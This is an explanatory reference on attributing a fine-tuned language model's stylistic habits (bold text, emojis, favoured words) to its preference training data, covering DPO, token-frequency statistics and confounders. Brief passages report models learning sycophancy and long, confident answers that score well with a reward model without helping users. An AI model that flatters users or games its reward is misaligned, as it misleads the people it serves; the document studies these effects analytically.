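# Attributing what a fine-tuned language model has learned to words and symbols in its training data

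## Tokens, fine-tuning and the question of what was learned

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is a language model that has gone through further training, known as fine-tuning or post-training, to make its answers useful. This training also tends to change the style of the writing. A model may start to put key phrases in bold, end its messages with an emoji, or use the same adjective in every second answer. To find out where such a habit came from, researchers can compare how often a word or symbol occurs in the model's outputs before and after training, and how often it occurs in the responses that the training encouraged and in those it discouraged. If it is more common after training and also more common in the encouraged responses, the training data are the likely source. How likely is harder to determine, and depends on how the training works.

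### Tokens and next-token probabilities

Language models do not work on letters, or strictly speaking on words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a single byte. The sentence "The goldfish slept soundly 🐟" might come out like this, with bars marking the cuts:

The | gold | fish | slept | sound | ly | 🐟

The split is only an illustration, since tokenizers divide text differently. Many attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "gold" at the start of a line and "gold" after a space are different tokens. Many also break a rare emoji into several bytes, none of which means anything alone. Formatting also takes up tokens. Most chatbots write in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold, so frequent bold text shows up in token counts as extra asterisks.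 Words, emojis, list markers and length are surface features, which are properties visible in the text itself, unlike correctness or helpfulness.

For every token in its fixed vocabulary, the model computes the probability that this token comes next, given the text so far. After "The capital of the United States is", the token for "Washington" gets a high probability and the token for "gold" a very low one. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

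$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token, so training that makes a whole response more probable must raise the probability of at least some of its tokens, each in its context.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text, mostly from the web. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make the token that actually followed more probable. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and may carry on past the answer to a question. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu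 3 405B, an assistant the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

The usual first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. It still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers written by people or other models. Lambert explains that the loss calculation leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to produce the answers and not the questions. Word counts of SFT data should likewise cover only the answers. The model learns the mannerisms of the examples as well as their helpful content. If the writers open every answer with "Certainly!", the model becomes more likely to start an answer that way.

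The next step usually relies on comparisons, because judging which of two answers is better often takes less effort than writing an ideal one. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred (many data sets call them "chosen" and "rejected"). The judge may be a person or another model. Lambert stresses that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A simple preference label covers a whole response, perhaps several hundred tokens long, and does not record whether the judge liked the facts, the tone or the headings.

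Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score $r$. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

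Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model only approximates what users want, a penalty is applied that grows as the language model moves away from the reference model, its version before this round of training. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well but helped users no more than shorter ones.

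### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones, measured against the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the RLHF objective just described. The model that best balances reward against distance from the reference model has a known form:

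$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

In this notation $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term in $Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so that awkward term cancels when the expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

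$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The first fraction is the probability it now gives the preferred response divided by the probability the reference model gave it, so its logarithm is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if less likely. The second fraction is the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The first logarithm minus the second measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. The factor $\beta$ scales this difference. When $\beta$ is large, a small departure from the reference model is enough to lower the loss, so the model stays close to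 where it began. The logistic function turns the scaled difference into a probability that the preferred response wins. The minus sign and outer logarithm penalise low values of that probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs.

The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. Before the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the dispreferred one by 5. The difference is 10, the logistic function returns 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.31. If instead the log-probability of the preferred response *falls* by 3 and that of the dispreferred one falls by 13, the difference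 is again 10 and the loss is the same.

According to Lambert, DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses, but lowers the dispreferred one more. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to text that appears in neither response, though Lambert adds that the practical effect is not well understood. This complicates tracing tokens to the training data, because a word can in principle become more common after DPO without having been more common in the preferred responses.

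The loss also weights the pairs unequally. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and that the update is larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

### Three claims about one habit

Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from versions of Tülu 3 70B before and after DPO. The earlier answer is four plain paragraphs, while the later one has numbered lists with a bold label on nearly every item. One pair of answers is weak evidence even that the model uses more bold after DPO. The claim that DPO taught it to do so because the preferred answers had more bold also requires evidence that they did, and that this caused the change.

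An invented example makes them easier to distinguish. A firm trains a cooking assistant with DPO. The double asterisk appears 400 times per million tokens in the assistant's answers before training and 3,000 times afterwards. In the training pairs, it appears 5,000 times per million tokens in the preferred responses and 2,000 times in the dispreferred ones.

The rise from 400 to 3,000 is the output shift, the change in how often a token appears in the model's outputs after training. Measuring it only requires counting the token in both versions' answers to the same prompts under the same settings, with enough answers that random sampling cannot explain the difference. The "before" version must be the reference model, because a comparison with the base model would also include the effects of SFT. This doesn't require the training data, so outsiders can measure an output shift wherever a developer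 has released both versions.

The data gap is the difference in a token's frequency between preferred and dispreferred training responses, in this case between 5,000 and 2,000. Measuring it also takes only counting, without running a model, but it requires access to the preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect them. Most public preference data come from models acting as judges. SFT has no dispreferred responses, so the nearest equivalent is to compare the example answers with what the model wrote before it was trained on them.

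A data gap can appear even if nobody liked bold text. Perhaps the judges liked recipes in clear steps, and the people or models that wrote clear steps also put the step titles in bold. The steps would then be a confounder, something that varies together with a token and may be the real reason responses containing it were preferred. The assistant could have learned to write in steps and added bold titles because the two often occurred together in its earlier training. Both counts would then be the same as if it had learned to use bold text itself.

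The causal claim is that the assistant's use of bold would have risen less, or not at all, if the preferred responses had not contained more bold than the rejected ones. To test this, the firm strips the asterisks from both responses in every pair, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, trains again from the same reference model with the same settings, and gives the resulting model the same prompts. If the frequency stays near 400, the surplus of bold in the data was needed for the rise. If it climbs to 2,800 anyway, something else in the pairs is enough to produce nearly all of the rise. A figure in between suggests a mixture of the two. Two training runs can differ by chance even on identical data, so the firm would want several runs with the asterisks and several without.

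Discarding every pair that contains bold would be quicker than editing the bold out of the text, but it would also discard most of the recipes written in steps, so the firm could not tell whether the bold or the steps had produced the habit. Editing out only the bold can also mislead. If bold and steps are each enough to produce the habit, removing either one changes little, and the firm might wrongly conclude that the bold text had played no part.

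Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often rely on weaker evidence. They can check whether tokens with a larger data gap also show a larger output shift, or whether the habit first appears at the training stage whose data contain the gap. Such findings make a causal explanation more believable, but they do not rule out the confounder, because a feature that occurs alongside the token will usually produce the same pattern.

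### Why an accidental habit matters

If the firm never asked for bold type in recipes, and retraining shows that the preference pairs caused it, then the training rewarded something nobody intended. The bold type is harmless, but there is no reason to think it is the only unintended behavior the training rewarded.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give this worry a formal shape. They treat the single reward as a bundle of separate scores $c_i$, one for each property of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. With $\pi_0$ for the model before training, the best model under that reward satisfies

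$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Some of the terms in the sum may belong to properties that merely go along with the preference labels, and the optimisation treats those no differently from the ones the developers had in mind. The neat sum assumes that the properties are statistically independent. The cooking assistant, with its bold titles and its steps, already breaks that assumption, which is why it is so hard to say which of the two the training rewarded.

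Other unintended rewards are more harmful. Lambert notes that preference data that give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate can reinforce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. He counts verbosity and formatting habits among the biases that are easier to detect and correct. Surface features are a convenient place to study how unintended rewards enter a model because a symbol such as an asterisk can be counted in seconds, while no single token marks flattery.

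Some changes of style are intended, though. Lambert argues that style is a large part of what makes an answer useful, and a firm may well want its recipes in bold-titled steps. Researchers can use counting and retraining to show where a habit came from, but to call it unintended they also need to know what the developers asked for, for instance from the instructions given to the people or models that labelled the pairs.

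## How token frequencies are compared, and why training changes them

The output shift and the data gap both compare how often a token occurs in two sets of responses. Researchers compute this comparison in several ways, and the choice of method can affect which token ranks first.

### Counts, shares and rates

Raw word counts mislead whenever one of the two collections being compared has more text. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the words Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion. Subtracting one party's raw counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look like Republican words, only because the Republicans had spoken more.

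The remedy is to divide by the amount of text. One way is to divide the count in each response by the length of that response, and then to average over the responses. If $n_t(y)$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in response $y$, and $|y|$ is the length of $y$ in tokens, the mean share of $t$ in a set $Y$ of responses is

$$s_t(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \frac{n_t(y)}{|y|}$$

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) studies what makes a preference pair useful for training. It uses this measure to compare a model's outputs before and after training, and to compare preferred responses with dispreferred ones, so that the shift in outputs and the gap in the data are in the same unit.

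The other way is to pool all the responses into one long text, divide the token's count by the length of the whole, and multiply by a million. This gives occurrences per million (opm):

$$\text{opm}_t(Y) = 10^6 \times \frac{\sum_{y \in Y} n_t(y)}{\sum_{y \in Y} |y|}$$

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) uses occurrences per million (opm) to compare how often two versions of Meta's Llama model use particular words.

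The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model gives one answer of 10 tokens and one of 990, and puts a single fish emoji in each. The mean share is 5.05 per cent, because the emoji makes up a tenth of the short answer. The pooled rate is 2,000 opm, or 0.2 per cent. A few very short answers can dominate the mean share, while the longest answers dominate the pooled rate. If the measures differ for a token, its use probably depends on answer length, and it helps to examine short and long answers separately.

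### Difference or ratio

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after training, producing 200,000 tokens each time. The double asterisk goes from 400 occurrences to 2,000. The word "nuanced", which we treat as a single token for simplicity, goes from 1 to 30.

| Token | Before | After | Difference in share | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| double asterisk | 400 (2,000 opm) | 2,000 (10,000 opm) | 0.8 percentage points | 5 | 400% |
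| "nuanced" | 1 (5 opm) | 30 (150 opm) | 0.0145 percentage points | 30 | 2,900% |

The asterisks rank first by difference, with an increase about 55 times as large, while "nuanced" ranks first by ratio, with 30 against 5. The percentage increase is the ratio minus one, times a hundred, so it always gives the same order as the ratio. Both rankings are correct. Over 1,000 answers, a user will notice 1,600 extra bold marks but probably not 29 extra uses of "nuanced", although the thirtyfold rise is the more distinctive change in vocabulary.

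The same thing happens with real data. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, cut news sentences in half, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write the second half, and compared the result with what the journalists had written. In English, "additionally" has the highest ratio of machine to human use. It occurs in 421 of 100,000 machine continuations and in none of the human ones, so Juzek adds a half to each count to avoid dividing by zero. "Emphasize" has the second-highest ratio, with 5,180 machine occurrences against 16 human ones, but its difference is more than ten times as large as that of "additionally". Juzek treats the two measures as complementary.

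Chance favours common words when they are ranked by the difference in shares, and rare words when they are ranked by the ratio. If "the" makes up 5 per cent of the text on both sides, random sampling will typically make its two shares differ by about 0.07 percentage points, nearly five times the rise of "nuanced". A word that occurs once on one side and four times on the other has quadrupled, which could easily be luck. In the Senate speeches, Monroe and colleagues found that the difference in shares put words like "to", "my" and "the" at the top, while the logarithm of the ratio favoured oddities such as the stem of "bankruptcy". Republicans were 5.4 times as likely as Democrats to use a form of "baby", which makes sense, but they were 7.4 times as likely to use "April".

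There are two common fixes, and Monroe and colleagues consider both poor. The first is to delete very common words before ranking. In a debate on abortion, this would delete "her", which has political content, and promote "Senate", which is merely the next most frequent word. The same problem arises with preference data. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that just 69 distinct tokens make up 55.1 per cent of the response text in HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that Anthropic released. When they kept only the frequent tokens in a sample of responses, an existing reward model's rankings agreed with the human labels 51.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 61.4 per cent when they deleted only the frequent tokens, and 67.8 per cent with the full responses.

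Saini and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop comes from feeding a reward model broken text. Frequent tokens as a group still seem to carry little information about preferences, but some of them may be informative. One list of frequent tokens that Saini and colleagues exclude from DPO's scoring includes several forms of the Markdown asterisk, so anyone who used such a list to clean up a token comparison would miss the bold text.

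The other patch is a minimum count. Juzek ignores words that occur in fewer than 20 machine continuations. Monroe and colleagues object that a threshold only removes the worst cases, and that the top of the list then fills up with words that barely passed it. Juzek's English list fits this description, since five of its top ten words occur between 24 and 44 times.

### The log-odds ratio with a prior

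Monroe and colleagues instead recommend dividing the size of each change by its uncertainty. Let $c_t$ be the count of token $t$ among $N$ tokens before training, and $c'_t$ its count among $N'$ tokens afterwards. The change in log-odds is

$$\hat\delta_t = \log\frac{c'_t+\alpha_t}{N'+\alpha_0-c'_t-\alpha_t} \;-\; \log\frac{c_t+\alpha_t}{N+\alpha_0-c_t-\alpha_t}$$

Each fraction is the odds of the token, its count divided by the count of everything else. For anything but the commonest tokens the odds are almost equal to the share, so $\hat\delta_t$ is close to the logarithm of the ratio in the table. The small numbers $\alpha_t$, which add up to $\alpha_0$, come from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution that describes which shares are plausible before anyone looks at the data. In practice they work like extra occurrences added to both sides, and they keep the formula finite when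 a count is zero. The variance of the estimate and the resulting z-score are approximately

$$\sigma^2(\hat\delta_t) \approx \frac{1}{c'_t+\alpha_t}+\frac{1}{c_t+\alpha_t}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\hat\delta_t}{\sigma(\hat\delta_t)}$$

With $\alpha_t = 0.01$ for every token, the double asterisk has a log-odds change of 1.62 and a z-score of 29.5. "Nuanced" has a larger change, 3.39, but a z-score of only 3.4, because it occurred just once before training, which is very little evidence of how rare it was. The z-score measures how strong the evidence is that the rate changed. With enough text, even a trivial change gets a huge z-score, so the z-score is a poor measure of how much the rate changed.

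A prior can also contain information about how common each token is. If $\alpha_t$ is proportional to the token's overall share, the formula pulls the estimates for both sides towards that share, most strongly for rare words. With a prior worth 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the text on each side, the estimated odds ratio of "nuanced" falls from about 30 to 12, while that of the asterisks falls only from 5 to 4.1. The z-score of "nuanced" nonetheless rises from 3.4 to 3.9, because the added occurrences also shrink the variance. The variance formula assumes counts much larger than the $\alpha_t$, and a word with one occurrence does not satisfy that. In the Senate data, a prior proportional to overall share removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republican top 20, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

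*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses the method to find the words that separate two groups of texts, with the same small $\alpha$ for every word. It computes each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks the word by the lower score, so that a word cannot reach the top because of a quirk in one benchmark.

### Thirty uses in two responses

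A third word, "saffron", also goes from 1 occurrence to 30. After training, "nuanced" occurs once in each of 30 responses, while all 30 uses of "saffron" are in two long answers about paella, 15 in each. Every measure that uses only the pooled counts gives the two words the same score. But there is far weaker evidence that the model has acquired a habit of using "saffron", because the increase may only reflect two answers that happened to dwell on the ingredient.

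The variance formula is wrong here because it treats every token as an independent draw. Tokens in the same response are not independent, since a response that mentions saffron once will probably mention it again. Separate responses are much closer to independent, so they are the right unit for estimating chance variation.

A bootstrap does this by simulation. It draws 1,000 responses at random from the 1,000 collected after training, putting each one back before the next draw, then counts the words and repeats this several thousand times. The count of "nuanced" will mostly lie between about 20 and 41. The count of "saffron" will range from 0 to 75, and in roughly one round in seven the word won't appear at all because the draw missed both paella answers. A bootstrap that drew single tokens would give both words the same narrow range. If both sides answer the same prompts, each draw should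 pick a prompt and take both of its answers. Preference pairs should likewise stay together.

We can also count the responses that contain a word at least once, in which case "saffron" goes from 1 response to 2. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) compares the share of scientific abstracts containing a word with the share expected from earlier years. For one word, the share in 2024 was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that a language model had worked on at least 4.5 per cent of that year's abstracts.

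A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), sharpens the estimate. "These" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 per cent. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the abstracts had help from a language model, the observed share $q$ is a mixture:

$$q = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{human}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{LLM}}$$

A word can appear in at most 100 per cent of the machine-assisted abstracts, so their share $\lambda$ must be at least $(0.50-0.33)/(1-0.33)$, or about 25 per cent. The ratio for "these" is only 1.5, so the word would not have stood out in a ranking by ratio.

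Counting responses has drawbacks too. If nine answers in ten already contain bold text, a fivefold rise in asterisks will barely change the count. Longer responses are also more likely to contain any given word. Juzek controls for length by looking only at a 12-word window in each continuation, which works for half-sentences but would discard nearly all of a typical chatbot answer.

### Testing thousands of tokens

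A comparison usually tests every token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would flag up to 2,500 even if training changed none of their frequencies. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives one in a million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. The asterisks are well above this threshold, but "nuanced" is below it at 3.4.

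This failure is due more to the z-score than to the word. If the two sides are equally long, chance alone would split 31 occurrences at least as unevenly as 1 to 30 about three times in a hundred million. An exact calculation like this is better for rare words than the z-score, but it too treats tokens as independent and would also pass "saffron".

In a very large corpus, nearly every difference in word frequency is statistically significant, even after correction for multiple tests. For each of 34 languages, Juzek tested whether the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most had changed in frequency in news text between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. All 34 changes were significant after a Bonferroni correction, with increases in 26 languages and decreases in 8. Juzek concedes that the size of the corpus, 7.1 billion words, probably contributed to this result.

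Repeating the measurement on fresh data is often a better check than setting a stricter threshold. Bhalla and colleagues split their preference data in half and keep only differences with the same sign in both halves, though they compare features inside a neural network rather than tokens. Saini and colleagues use one set of pairs to estimate whether each token leans towards the preferred or the dispreferred side, then check whether the leaning recurs in other pairs. It recurs more strongly among less frequent tokens.

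An investigator tracing a habit to its source can also save work by taking the ten tokens that rose most in the outputs and looking up only those ten in the training data. Because the second step involves only ten tests, a difference in frequency in the data needs much weaker evidence to be credible than if it had been the largest of 50,000.

### One word, several tokens

A word or symbol often corresponds to several tokens, although everything so far assumes it is just one. In *Diff Mining* (2026), a ranking of tokens linked to one model's fine-tuning contains "AI" in at least seven forms, which differ in capitals or in a preceding space, full stop or underscore, so each form gets only part of the evidence. Markdown symbols are divided in the same way. In the frequency list of Saini and colleagues, `**` and `**:` are different tokens, so counting only `**` would miss a good deal of bold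 text.

A token that is only part of a word or symbol can also mislead, because different words or symbols can share it. For example, many emojis begin with the same bytes, so a rise in the frequency of one of those bytes shows that some emoji became more common, but not which one.

It is usually safer to turn the tokens back into text and count words, emojis or bold phrases there. This is essential when the two models use different tokenizers. Juzek also groups the forms of a word by dictionary entry and part of speech, so that "delve" and "delves" are counted together, while "patient" the noun and "patient" the adjective are counted separately. But grouping can hide a pattern tied to one form, such as beginning every answer with a capitalised "Certainly" and hardly using the word elsewhere.

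### Shares that must add up to one

More data cannot fix a basic problem with comparing shares, which is that they add up to one, so if one token's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall. In the example, the double asterisk gained 0.8 percentage points. If everything else keeps the same proportions, "the" falls from 5.00 to 4.96 per cent, although the model uses it as often as before relative to other words. This drop would go unnoticed with 200,000 tokens on each side, but with 20 million the z-score would be about −6, and an unwary reader might look for a reason why the model had started to avoid "the".

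A change in answer length can also change a token's share. In one of Huang and Goyal's experiments, the average length of the answers fell from 1,502 to 1,166 after training. If the model had ended every answer with exactly one emoji before and after training, the emoji's share would have risen by about 29 per cent just because the answers were shorter. Counting tokens per response avoids this, but then a model that writes longer answers will use more of nearly every token. Bhalla and colleagues warn that some features can look typical of preferred responses only because those responses are longer. It helps to report the count per response, the share and the average length together, and to leave formatting marks out of the total when comparing words.

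### Why training changes token counts

So far the comparison has only been descriptive. Two small calculations show why training changes token counts and when the data gap should predict the output shift. Both are original to this reference and simplify real training considerably.

The first starts from the formula for the model that best balances reward against distance from the reference model, which Bhalla and colleagues describe as an exponential tilt of the old probabilities. With $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the tilt, the formula is

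$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z_\eta(x)}$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is the old model. The expected count of token $t$ in an answer to prompt $x$ is $M_t(\eta) = \sum_y \pi_\eta(y \mid x)\, n_t(y)$. As $\eta$ increases, the log-probability of a response changes at the rate $r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$, its reward minus the average reward. The expected count therefore changes at the rate

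$$\frac{dM_t}{d\eta} = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[n_t\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\eta[r])\big] = \text{Cov}_\eta(n_t, r)$$

so for a slight tilt

$$M_t(\eta) \approx M_t(0) + \eta\,\text{Cov}_0(n_t, r)$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the token tend to get more reward, and negative if they tend to get less. It depends only on how the token's frequency and the reward varied together in the old model's answers, whether or not the token affected the reward.

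For example, a cooking assistant might write half its answers as steps, with 6 double asterisks each, and half as plain paragraphs, with 2 each. The reward is 1 for steps and 0 otherwise, regardless of bold text. The covariance between the reward and the number of double asterisks is 1, so a tilt of $\eta = 0.5$ should raise the average number from 4 to about 4.5 (the exact figure is 4.49). If the reward were instead 0.25 per double asterisk, regardless of steps, answers in steps would still receive a reward exactly 1 higher than the others. The trained model would be identical, so we could not tell which reward had produced it by comparing outputs.

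More generally, suppose the reward pays an amount $a$ for each occurrence of the token, plus an amount $s$ for everything else about the response. Then

$$\text{Cov}_0(n_t, r) = a\,\text{Var}_0(n_t) + \text{Cov}_0(n_t, s)$$

The term with $a$ is the token's own effect and the other term is the contribution of confounders. Token counts only show their sum.

Some less obvious consequences follow. The covariance is between different answers to one prompt, so a word does not gain merely because it belongs to topics on which the model scores well. A token whose count never varies between the answers to a prompt has no covariance with anything, so training cannot make it more common by this route, however much the judges like it. Length matters as well. The token's pooled share $f_t$, its expected count divided by the expected length, initially changes at the rate

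$$\frac{df_t}{d\eta} = \frac{\text{Cov}_0\big(n_t - f_t\,|y|,\; r\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0|y|}$$

The expression $n_t - f_t|y|$ is the token's count minus the count expected in an answer of that length. If the reward favours only long answers, most counts rise, but if a token is spread evenly through the text, its share of the text does not change.

The approximation is accurate only for a slight tilt. A typical setting of $\beta = 0.1$ means $\eta = 10$, for which the formula predicts 14 double asterisks per answer in the cooking example. The true number is just under 6, because the count can barely rise further once nearly every answer is in steps. The formula gives the direction in which a count starts to move, but not a reliable estimate of its final value.

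### Confounders in practice

More data reduce sampling error but not confounding. With a million pairs, a researcher can measure the size of a gap very precisely and still not know what the judges liked.

Using pairs removes some confounders, but not differences between the writers. Both responses answer the same prompt, so a word cannot show a data gap just because popular questions call for it. But if one model wrote most of the preferred responses and another wrote most of the dispreferred ones, every mannerism that differs between the two models will appear as a data gap. The emojis that Huang and Goyal traced to such pairs could be one of these mannerisms.

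Statistical adjustment can help with the rest. Monroe and colleagues object to methods that predict a senator's party from the senator's words, because party influences word choice and not the other way round. The same objection applies to an output shift, where the version of the model determines the text. A preference label is different because the judge reads the text before choosing, so it makes sense to fit the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward that is a weighted sum of measured features, such as the number of asterisks, the number of steps and the length. If the weight on asterisks drops to zero once the number of steps is included, the steps are the better explanation. This requires enough answers that have bold or steps but not both, and it can adjust only for features that have been measured.

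### The DPO update in a model without context

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so its effect on a token should depend on the data gap. The second calculation makes this precise for a very crude model. Saini and colleagues write the DPO update as a sum over the tokens of both responses:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_i \mid x, y^+_{<i}) - \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_i \mid x, y^-_{<i})\right]$$

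Here $m$ is the scaled difference inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before position $i$. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair at the start of training, and it weights the pairs unequally once their values of $m$ differ.

Now suppose that the model ignores context and gives token $t$ the same probability $p_t$ at every position. It has one adjustable number per token, the logit $\theta_t$, and $p_t = e^{\theta_t}/\sum_s e^{\theta_s}$. Raising $\theta_t$ slightly changes the log-probability of a response at the rate $n_t(y) - |y|\,p_t$, the actual count minus the count the model expects in a response of that length. Putting this into the DPO update gives

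$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_t} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\,n_t(y^+) - n_t(y^-) - \big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)\,p_t\,\Big]$$

The bracket contains the difference in a token's count between the preferred and dispreferred responses, corrected for their difference in length. This correction can cancel the whole difference in counts. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, 15 of them "the", and the dispreferred response has 200 tokens, 10 of them "the". If the model already uses "the" for 5 per cent of its tokens, the correction is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which equals the difference in counts, so the logit of "the" does not change.

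The update can even move a logit in the opposite direction from the gap in shares. Suppose the double asterisk occurs 4 times in a preferred response of 300 tokens and 3 times in a dispreferred response of 200, and makes up 0.2 per cent of the model's own text. The bracket is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the update raises the logit, even though the token's share is lower in the preferred response (1.33 against 1.5 per cent).

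The end-of-response marker is also a token, and it occurs once in every response, long or short. Its gap is therefore zero, so when preferred responses are longer, only the negative correction remains. The marker then becomes less likely, and the model writes longer answers.

Because probabilities must add up to one, a token's probability rises only if its logit update is larger than the average update, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. For a given update, the gain is proportional to the probability the token already had. Two tokens with the same length-corrected gap therefore grow by the same percentage in the first small step, even if one is a thousand times as common as the other. In this model, at least, it makes sense to compare the corrected gap in counts with the *ratio* of output frequencies rather than their difference, which would mostly pick out tokens that were common to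 begin with.

Real models break nearly all of these assumptions. They use context, so DPO can make asterisks more likely at the start of a list item and less likely in the middle of a sentence. Early tokens also affect later ones. If training makes answers more likely to open with "1.", more of them may become numbered lists with bold labels on every item, even though the probability of bold within a numbered list has not changed.

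The tokens also share parameters. Saini and colleagues, who leave the most frequent tokens out of the DPO score, point out that training can still change those tokens' probabilities indirectly. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, so changes are no longer proportional to the gradient, even in the crude model. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses, the lost probability may go to tokens found in neither.

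## Emojis and digits: training on pairs from two different sources

If preference pairs teach a model its surface habits, the tokens with the largest data gaps should be among those that rise most in its outputs. Huang and Goyal tested this in two pilot studies. In each study, one source wrote all the preferred responses and another wrote all the dispreferred ones. Nobody compared the two responses in a pair, so a habit that appears after training could come from any consistent difference between the sources, but not from a judge's taste.

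### A chat model with more symbols

In the first study, Huang and Goyal started with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older assistant from Meta. They took 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, and collected two answers to each. The preferred answer always came from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT and the dispreferred one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a weaker model. They then trained LLaMA-2 on the pairs with DPO, going through the data twice.

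They tested the result on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model (here GPT-4o-mini) compares each answer with one by a version of GPT-4. LLaMA-2's raw win rate fell from 10.43 to 8.99 per cent. Its length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, rose from 12.57 to 13.26 per cent. The average answer shrank from 1,502 to 1,166 characters. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so the shorter answers may explain the lower raw win rate.

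Huang and Goyal think the new style made the answers worse. AlpacaEval alone is weak evidence for this, because with only 805 prompts, a win rate near 10 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point. Other benchmarks support the claim better. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, fell from 8.90 to 6.68 per cent, and the score on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of existing tests, fell from 24.55 to 20.55.

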